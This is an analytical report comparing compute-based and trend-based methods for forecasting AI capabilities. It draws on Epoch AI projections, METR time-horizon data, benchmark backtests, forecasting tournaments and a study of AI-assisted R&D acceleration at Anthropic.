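The result is meant as an upper limit on the compute required. A model that nobody can tell from an expert must be about as competent as one, but a model can also be competent without resembling a person, as Go programs have shown. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), an outside review, describes the method as a forecast of an upper bound on compute that holds only if scaling laws continue. Epoch AI tried to correct for the upward bias by moving its estimates towards $10^{25}$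 FLOP. For example, a requirement of $10^{32}$ FLOP became $10^{30}$.

Epoch AI combined these requirements with projections of spending, chips and algorithms. The published model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and a median date of 2029. Epoch AI cautioned that these were the outputs of a simple model and not its authors' overall views. The results changed as Epoch AI revised the model. In July 2023 it replaced a staff poll on algorithmic progress with an estimate from computer vision. It raised the growth rates for investment and algorithms in October, and in January 2024 it dropped the assumption that transformative AI would certainly arrive this century.

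Changes in training since then have weakened the link between loss and ability. Much of the skill of reasoning models comes from training that rewards them for solving problems, which need not make them better at predicting text. The scaling law may still hold for pretraining but leave out a growing part of what makes a model useful. Forecasters can avoid inferring ability from loss by fitting benchmark scores directly to compute, but then they depend on tests again.

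### How long compute can keep growing

Current projections of compute rest on much better data than those of 2020. Epoch AI tracks chips, data centers and spending separately:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | about 5-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold |
| Capacity of the largest data center, since August 2024 | 3.3-fold (doubling every 7 months) |
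| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold |

These rates can't all continue for long. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's supply of AI computing grows 2.5-fold, the largest run's share of the supply doubles every year. If that share starts at 1%, it would reach 100% in less than seven years. Developers can put this off by training for longer, but a run lasting several years would be out of date before it finished.

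The leading companies' share of computing sets an earlier limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If they started at 25% and the world's total grew 2.5-fold a year, they would need the entire total in about three years if their own compute grew fourfold a year, or in seven to eight years if it grew threefold. These dates are rough, since the total could also grow faster than 2.5-fold a year, as it did in 2023.

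Spending on compute would reach its limit on a similar schedule. Epoch AI estimates that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in all of 2023. In its 2023 model, Epoch AI assumed that the world would never spend more than about 0.01% to 1.5% of its annual output on a single training run, or between $16 billion and $1.7 trillion. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would pass the top of that range in 2029, though its spending covers all its computing and a single run costs less.

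Serving users also requires chips that could be used for training. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Better software and hardware ease some of the shortage by letting capacity for running AI agents grow faster than raw computing power, 4.6-fold in a year compared with 2.6-fold. But a shortage would still push developers to choose between serving users and training the next model, so training compute could grow more slowly even if total computing power stayed on trend.

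### What algorithmic efficiency measures

Even a perfect projection of compute would leave the growth of effective compute very uncertain. The undated slides *AI accelerating AI progress* multiply fourfold annual growth in training compute by a 2.5-fold annual gain from algorithms to get tenfold annual growth in effective compute. Newer estimates of the algorithmic gain are much higher.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year among frontier models, though estimates range from 1-fold to 50-fold depending on the models used for calibration. For the most compute-efficient models, the central estimate is ninefold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates a drop of 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released from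 2023 to 2025.

MIRI's higher figures track the smallest amount of training compute that has since been enough to match each level of capability some model had already reached. They also include post-training, which Epoch AI's older estimate of about threefold leaves out. The estimates of 16 and 60 differ because one is the median across capability levels and the other is a subjectively weighted average. For the next year, MIRI expected a 20-fold gain, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

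With training compute growing fivefold a year, these estimates imply very different growth in effective compute:

| Estimate | Yearly efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 15-fold | 1.2 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, frontier models | 6-fold | 30-fold | 1.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 9-fold | 45-fold | 1.7 |
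| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 80-fold | 1.9 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 300-fold | 2.5 |

A catch-up rate like MIRI's is suitable for forecasting when a smaller company could match today's best model, but it is probably too high for predicting the best model itself. Once someone has reached a capability, others can copy the methods or train on the first model's outputs, which is known as distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out distilled models because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the model they learned from.

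All of these estimates have a deeper problem, which is that they infer efficiency from performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates capability $C$ to training compute $F$ by

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

and treats any rise in $b$ as better algorithms. The researchers estimated $k$ from families of models that differ in size but share the same training method. Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

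A rough version of the calculation uses the frontier's overall gain of 0.55 units a year. Fivefold growth in compute explains $0.168 \times \ln 5 = 0.27$ units, or about half. Algorithms account for the other 0.28 units. Producing the same gain with compute alone would take $e^{0.28/0.168}$, or about 5.3, times as much compute, which is close to the published figure of 6.

The 0.28 units are a residual that includes everything that raised scores apart from the recorded compute. Most definitions of algorithmic progress cover part of this, such as better training data. But the residual also includes unrecorded post-training compute, efforts to do well on particular tests, and errors in the compute estimates. Input projection therefore depends on the performance trend for its least certain input, even though it was meant to avoid relying on that trend.

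*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) avoids much of this circularity by measuring individual improvements in experiments. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000-fold. The experiments and related calculations account for a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.25-fold a year, and leave a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Most of the measured gain came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the design behind current language models. That switch produced a gain of about 350-fold at the scale of the largest models of 2023. A forecaster who extends the decade's average rate assumes that developers will keep finding improvements of that size.

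The gains also depended heavily on scale. All the tested improvements together cut the compute needed to reach the performance of a Transformer trained with $10^{15}$ FLOP by only a factor of 7.9. Some of what forecasters record as algorithmic progress therefore appears only when developers use more compute. If compute growth slowed, measured efficiency gains would probably slow too, and a forecast that multiplied separate growth rates for compute and efficiency would be too high.

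### When the errors cancel

The residual problem matters less if a forecaster uses the same data to estimate efficiency and to convert effective compute into capability, because errors in the two steps largely offset each other. The table repeats the rough calculation above with the lowest, average and highest values of $k$ from the Llama models. The last two columns show the forecast gain in capability for the next year, assuming algorithms keep contributing as much as before.

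| $k$ | Implied efficiency gain | Growth in effective compute | Gain if compute grows 5-fold | Gain if compute grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 20-fold | 98-fold | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 0.168 | 5.3-fold | 26-fold | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 3.1-fold | 16-fold | 0.55 | 0.41 |

The estimates of effective compute differ by a factor of six, but they give identical forecasts if compute keeps growing at its old rate. A lower $k$ implies more algorithmic progress, but also that each multiplication of effective compute raises capability less. While compute growth is steady, projecting inputs therefore gives the same forecast as extending the capability trend. The two forecasts differ only when an input's growth rate changes, and even then the uncertainty about $k$ moves the forecast by just 0.06 units.

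The cancellation fails when the target comes from another source, as in the biological anchors. A target based on a brain's activity stays the same when a forecaster raises the estimate of algorithmic progress, so the forecast date moves earlier. If the target is 12 orders of magnitude away, growth of 15-fold a year reaches it in about ten years, and growth of 300-fold a year reaches it in less than five. The same applies to the Direct Approach, whose requirement comes from a scaling law and a guess about human judges. Dates from either method deserve much less confidence than a forecast of next year's capability from inputs fitted to recent models.

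Forecasters who mainly trust performance trends can still benefit from knowing about inputs. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extends a 170-day doubling time for METR's 80% time horizon and reaches month-long tasks in about four years. The author doubts an extrapolation that long, partly because compute growth will probably start to slow near the end of it. Forecasters could not have predicted that slowdown from the time horizons measured in 2025 alone.

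## Which method has predicted better so far

Compute-based forecasts have done fairly well at telling developers what a planned model will score, given the compute it will get, as long as it is not too much larger than earlier models. Outsiders usually want to know what the best model from any developer will score on a future date. In the most direct comparison on that question, forecasts based on release dates were slightly more accurate than those based on compute. Most of the forecasts that have come due underestimated progress, but two prominent ones made in early 2025 overestimated it.

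### Release date against compute

Pimpale and colleagues ran that comparison on 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method only to the earlier groups.

Each of the six methods starts from either release date or training compute. The one-step methods fit an S-curve directly from that input to the benchmark score. The two-step methods first fit a straight line from the input to a general measure of ability, then an S-curve from ability to the score. One measure is Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The other is PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. The second step has the advantage of using data from every model, because weak and strong models should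 follow the same curve from ability to score.

The table shows the typical error (root mean square) in percentage points for models at the frontier:

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted better than compute on both two-step routes and slightly worse on the direct one. The evidence is thin, because each group contained few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The two columns also measure errors on different sets of models, because the researchers counted a model as frontier for release date if no earlier model had beaten it, and for compute if no model with less compute had.

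The order reversed when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, including those behind the frontier. Predictions from compute were then off by 10.2 points, and those from release date by 14.6. We would expect this because developers release large and small models in the same month, and only compute distinguishes them. At the frontier, release date also reflects improvements in methods, which compute doesn't measure.

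### Their forecast for January 2026

The researchers then forecast the scores of AI agents on three benchmarks. They predicted Elo from release date, then predicted scores from Elo. PC-1 had done better, but they chose Elo because nearly every leading model has a public rating. They could not use compute because developers no longer published it for most frontier models.

They made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The lower one used only their own runs of 17 models in a simple harness. The higher one added the best published results, many from harnesses built for this benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

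| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 54% | 74% |
| Best published score | 87% | 81% |

Both results are for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported the higher score in November 2025, and the lower one comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard, where every model runs in the same minimal harness. That harness differs from the one in the forecast, so the first comparison is rough.

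The forecast for the best score was too high by about 6 points, which is within the typical error of the backtest. The forecast for a simple harness was too low by about 20 points, or twice the typical error. The researchers had warned that progress might be faster than they predicted, because their data came almost entirely from models without much reasoning training. They also expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate harnesses, but the actual gap was about 7, evidently because newer models needed much less help from the software around them.

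Faults in the benchmark make the result harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If a model could pass none of these fairly, its highest legitimate score would be about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

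On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score of 0.73 for January 2026. They expected a score of 1, which they treated as expert level, around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) allows a rough check. On the four RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always pass, it succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later, succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR counts an attempt as a success if it reaches the average human score after about eight hours, which need not equal 1 on the original scale, but the jump suggests that the December date was too late. It also shows that a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend heavily on the month in which someone checks it, because a fitted curve rises smoothly while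 the best models' scores rise in jumps.

### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Compute-based forecasts have a longer record, most of it on models whose compute is already known. Owen's 2024 study for Epoch AI fitted S-curves to MMLU and BIG-Bench scores and tested how well the curves predicted the scores of models with ten times as much compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on a hard subset of BIG-Bench and 18 points for individual tasks.

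In 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that a single component, PC-1, explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores, and they used three such components to predict performance on other tests. Pimpale and colleagues, who adopted PC-1 from this work, object that the method needs several benchmark scores from a new model family before it can predict anything else about that family. Forecasters therefore can't apply it directly to models that don't exist yet.

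Much of this research used multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, instead tested mathematics problems for which the model has to write out a solution. They used Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training. Their law has the same form as the scaling law for loss:

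$$-\ln(\text{pass rate}) = E + \frac{C_0}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and $E$, $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are constants to fit. The pass rate is the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. The researchers set aside the models trained with the most compute, fitted the law to the rest and predicted the performance of the largest one, which took about $2.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP to train.

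With one attempt per problem, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a model within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. With 10,000 attempts, the limit was about 1.5 orders of magnitude. Even within that range, the error for one attempt was around 10% of the logarithm on the left of the equation. If the true pass rate were 10%, that error would produce a forecast of about 8% or 13%.

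Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so it increases by two orders of magnitude in roughly 2.9 years and by 1.5 orders in about 2.1 years. An outsider's forecasts will probably be useful over a shorter period, because frontier models three years apart differ in training data and methods, while all Pythia models shared both.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried a law based on the probability each model assigns to a correct written solution. Its fitted constants were stable even when the fit used only models trained with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. Its predictions were no more accurate overall, so stable constants alone are weak evidence of a good forecast.

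Small models cause another problem, because they often score zero on hard tests and leave nothing to extrapolate. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models hints. One kind of hint reveals the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. More help raises accuracy smoothly, in much the same way as more compute. The core of their law is an S-curve in both:

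$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3$$

In this equation, $C$ is the logarithm of compute, or of model size, and $H$ is the amount of help. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. If a hint raises the log-odds as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would, a small model with that hint should score the same as a model with 100 times the compute and no help. The researchers fit the law to small models at every level of help, then set $H$ to zero to predict a large model's ordinary score.

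One test used models trained with at most $10^{20}$ FLOP to predict the performance of one trained with $10^{23}$ FLOP, a thousand times as much. The large model solved 25.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low, and adding models up to $10^{22}$ FLOP only reduced its error to 12 points. The test used a third kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word the small model wrote.

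Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The main comparisons cover cases where some models in a family score zero and others don't, which is where ordinary scaling laws work worst. The simpler hints need only worked solutions and a change to the prompt, so outsiders could use them on public models. They might have helped forecast scores on ARC-AGI-3, where the best frontier model scored 0.5% at launch, if someone had first written solutions in a suitable form.

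The training recipe stays nearly constant within each of these families. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested what happens as recipes change. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given amount of pretraining compute. In three tests covering models up to March 2025, they fitted this boundary to open models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If the relationship between compute and attainable scores had stayed the same, about 2% of the newer models would have scored above the boundary.

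On four benchmarks, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, the share of new models that beat the performance boundary predicted from compute was within two percentage points of the expected share. More models than expected beat the boundary on competition mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on following instructions, because developers were getting more out of the same compute. Compute alone may therefore be enough to predict performance on the first four benchmarks a few months ahead, but a forecast for mathematics also has to account for improvements in methods.

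Stability within two points is a loose standard, because up to 4% of new models could exceed a boundary meant for 2%. Compute also helped only modestly, with an average calibration error of 2.2 percentage points for the S-curve in compute and 3.6 points for a fixed score that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues checked only new models within the range of compute they had already seen, not larger ones.

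### One year of the time horizon

METR's time horizon allows a check on performance extrapolation in which the forecaster has to choose how much history to use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in late February 2025, a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Opus 4.5 followed 273 days after it and Opus 4.6 after 346 days. A forecast for either date is

$$h = 1 \text{ hour} \times 2^{d/D}$$

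where $d$ is the number of days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $D$ is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Late November 2025 | Early February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to April 2025 | 2.5 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 only | 3.8 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025 | 4.2 hours | 6.2 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025 | 8.4 hours | 15 hours |
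| METR's measurement | | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |

The long-run trend was much too slow. It predicted a time horizon of 3.2 hours for February 2026, about a quarter of the measured value and outside METR's 95% interval. Even a doubling time of 166 days, the fast end of Kwa and colleagues' confidence interval, gives only 4.2 hours. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after Kwa and colleagues published their paper. At one doubling every 207 days, they would have grown 2.5-fold.

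Correcting an error in the starting value would not make the slow forecast accurate. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and starting from 106 would raise the forecast for February to 5.6 hours. But errors in different models' horizons tend to go in the same direction, so Opus 4.6's horizon would probably be higher too.

The forecast based on an 89-day doubling time comes closest in February, but nobody could have made it a year earlier. METR calculated that doubling time in January 2026 from data that included Opus 4.5, so the fit already contained most of the growth it appears to predict. The 131-day figure has the same problem. The 207-day fit also includes one model from after the starting date, o3, but this made little difference.

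The 143-day doubling time is the only one in the table that used no data from after February 2025. Its forecast of 5.4 hours was less than half the measured value, though just inside the interval. It was still more accurate than the long-run trend, even though Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in a fit to so few recent models. A forecaster in early 2025 would have done well to give the recent trend more weight, but one year is not enough to make that a general rule. The long-run trend would have been more accurate if progress had slowed in 2025.

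A fairer test of the 89-day rate starts from Opus 4.5, the last model used to fit it. Over the 73 days to Opus 4.6, that rate predicts a rise from 5.3 hours to 9.4, while the rates for 2023 onwards and 2019 onwards predict 7.8 and 6.9 hours. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. That estimate and the figures above predate the March correction. All three forecasts are below that estimate but within the corrected interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so this test can't show which rate is most accurate.

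The measured value also depends on how METR analyses its data. METR tried several reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6, and most shortened the horizon. The last column below gives the doubling time that would lead from 60 minutes to each result:

| Analysis | Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 12 hours | 97 days |
| Capping all task lengths at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours | about 102 days |
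| Treating all attempts at tasks under 15 minutes as successes | 9 hours | 109 days |
| Rough correction for errors in task lengths | about 8.4 hours | 113 days |
| Lowest of the alternative curves | about 8 hours | 115 days |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 122 days |

With private tasks only, the 131-day forecast is about an hour too low and the 89-day forecast is about twice the measured value. The difference comes mainly from a few public RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because the model is good at this kind of optimisation problem. The correction for errors in task lengths is the least certain, and METR can't rule out a reduction from 0% to 60%.

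None of the analyses in the table brings the horizon close to 3.2 hours. They don't establish whether the doubling time over that year was closer to three months or four. METR also doesn't measure every leading model, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against treating the results as a complete record of the most capable ones. If METR missed a more capable model, the long-run forecast was even further off.

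### Forecasts that people made

Some forecasters use trends but adjust them by judgement. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks over the next four years. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The results for June 2022 were:

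| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool a model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Progress was faster than expected on the first three and slower on the last. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to reach about 52% in 2025, but the progress they expected to take four years took one. MATH scores had hardly any trend to extend, and the jump came from Minerva, a Google model trained further on scientific and mathematical text. A projection of compute alone would not have revealed Google's plan to train such a model either.

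The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Four of its questions concerned AI progress on benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, superforecasters more than experts. On average, superforecasters gave about a 10% probability to what actually happened, and experts in the field gave about 25%. Superforecasters gave roughly a 2% probability to an AI system achieving a gold-medal result at the Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 9%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such results in July 2025. The institute reported in 2026 that recent results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

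*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes month by month how AI might advance to superhuman systems by the end of 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months. For example, the scenario had the best agents scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, but the leading score that August was about 75%. The 65% figure is only a rough guide, because the group graded its own work and combined very different quantities into one number.

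These records don't show that optimists or pessimists are generally right. The 2021 contest and the 2022 tournament came before much of the growth in AI spending, while *AI 2027* described an unusually fast path in which AI systems soon speed up AI research. SWE-bench Verified is also the benchmark on which Pimpale and colleagues predicted too high a best score. Because both misses were on the same flawed test, they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

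Ajeya Cotra is an expert who knew METR's data well, but her forecast of January 14, 2026 was still too low. Her median for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 hours. She had started from the long-run growth rate, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and added a little in case the recent speed-up was real. She withdrew the forecast in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February.

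She gave more weight to individual tasks than to that estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, though only four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be more than 100 hours at the end of 2026. METR's older suite can't show whether she is right, because METR has warned since May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If horizons grew from 12 hours at the rate METR reported in November, one doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 95 hours by the end of December.

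Cotra's biological anchors report also underestimated the pace of progress, at least in algorithmic efficiency. But its predicted date for transformative AI has not arrived, so nobody can yet score the forecast as a whole.

### Why there is no long head-to-head test

The two methods can't yet be compared fairly, because no one has used each of them to predict the same result at the same time, several years ahead. METR introduced its time horizon measure in March 2025, so the oldest forecasts based on it are less than two years old. Leading models already score near the maximum on older benchmarks such as MMLU, and the biological anchors report did not predict benchmark scores.

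Researchers can try to compare the two methods on old data, but they often lack compute figures for the most important models. People who design a backtest in 2026 also know that reasoning models appeared in 2024. Even if they exclude later data from the fit, they may choose a curve or starting year that suits what followed.

A few years of results would also be weak evidence about which method predicts better. If two methods were equally good and each year's winner were independent of the others, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that the same method won five years in a row. Adding more benchmarks helps less than it seems to, because a single advance such as reasoning training raises scores on many of them at once.

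The past is a poor test of the two methods because training compute has grown steadily, and they give almost the same forecast when it does. Comparing their track records would mostly compare the forecasters' choices of curve and time window.

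## What happens to a performance trend when its inputs change

A trend line shows how fast scores have risen but not why, so forecasters can't use it to predict when that rate will change or in which direction. Compute growth could slow as developers run short of chips and money, which should make scores rise more slowly. AI systems could also speed up AI research, which should make scores rise faster. To predict either change, forecasters need a model of how inputs produce performance.

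The commentary *METR Time Horizons* describes a scenario in which the doubling time of METR's time horizon returns from about 3.5 months to seven by the end of 2026. Growth slows in this scenario because developers can't keep scaling up reinforcement learning as quickly once it uses a sizable share of their compute. METR's November update reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by then, though a fit to many months of data would be slow to reveal one.

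### From compute growth to horizon growth

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues published a model that converts any path of compute into a path for the time horizon. It starts from two equations. In the first, the horizon $h$ depends on effective compute, which is training compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$:

$$h = f(AC)$$

The second describes how algorithms improve, and adapts a standard economic model of research:

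$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$E$ is the compute that developers use for experiments. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much research speeds up when developers run more experiments, and $\beta$ sets how much harder it becomes to find improvements as the easy ones run out.

Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. Algorithmic progress therefore slows when $A^{\beta}$ rises faster than $E^{\lambda}$ and speeds up when it rises more slowly. Growth settles at the rate where the two rise equally fast, which is $g_A = (\lambda/\beta)\,g_E$, where $g$ is a growth rate in logarithms. Because compute has grown so fast, Whitfill and colleagues expect half of any such adjustment to happen within months.

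Combining the two equations gives

$$g_h = \gamma\left(g_C + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Between 2019 and 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of total research compute, everything in the equation except $\gamma$ is constant, so $\gamma$ must be constant as well. The growth rate of the horizon is then proportional to the growth rate of compute, and halving one halves the other. Halving here applies to logarithms, so it means going from fourfold growth a year to twofold.

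The historical data can't confirm this, because the logarithms of any two exponentially growing quantities will look proportional. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in log horizons within each family, and for 95% after a correction for each model's compute efficiency. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, so the values are rough, and they levelled off slightly for the largest models.

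This test supports only the first equation. It can't show that algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is the more disputable half of the model. An example shows how much depends on it. The researchers estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.454 and algorithmic gains at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute grows 14-fold and the horizon grows $14^{0.454} = 3.3$-fold, which is one doubling every seven months. That match with METR's original trend is no confirmation, because they derived the 3.5 from the trend. Now suppose that compute growth falls to twofold a year:

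| What happens to algorithmic progress | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|
| It slows in proportion to compute | 14 months |
| It also depends on research staff, who keep growing in number | about 13 months |
| It continues at 3.5-fold a year | about 9 months |

The second row uses a check by Whitfill and colleagues in which OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. In that check, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

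The main model assumes that research labour has no effect, whether humans or AI systems supply it. This excludes what the researchers call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve the algorithms that make them better at research, so that each improvement leads to more without additional compute. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable and say that the model applies only until such a process begins.

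### Where the seven-year delay comes from

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's forecasts of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. On that path, OpenAI's compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. The researchers assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards.

Under this projection, a month-long horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the remaining growth has to happen after the slowdown. For models in METR's original data, the 80% horizon was about two to two and a half doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. Those doublings take 14 to 18 months under the simple trend but roughly four years under the projection.

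As a simplified case, suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away arrives half a year late, while one ten doublings away arrives almost three years late. Because the doubling time doubles, the delay equals the time the old trend would still have needed after the slowdown began.

The delays grow if larger models gain less and less from extra compute, as the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data might suggest. When the researchers allowed for this, the delay in reaching a week-long horizon at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven.

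They describe the projection as mainly illustrative, and it depends heavily on the seven-month doubling time. At the more recent rate of one doubling every 129 days, the 50% horizon would reach one month in mid-2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The 80% horizon would reach one month during 2028, so the slowdown would delay it by far less than seven years.

That faster pace is also a problem for the model. Shortening the doubling time from 207 days to 129 days means growing 1.6 times as fast. If compute had been growing fourfold a year, proportionality would require its growth to have risen to about ninefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Either compute for experiments grew much faster than compute for training, or something else sped up progress.

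### METR's study inside Anthropic

Anthropic let METR look for that other cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, algorithmic efficiency and the scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

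The main public measurement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that the company made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

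The estimate depends on which models the fit includes:

| Basis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's figure in its Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later speed-up, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

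METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though compute still contributed to progress. METR guessed that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also describes as very uncertain. If Anthropic's progress is now twice as fast as before, AI assistance adds 0.8 times the old pace, and without it Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times that pace. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

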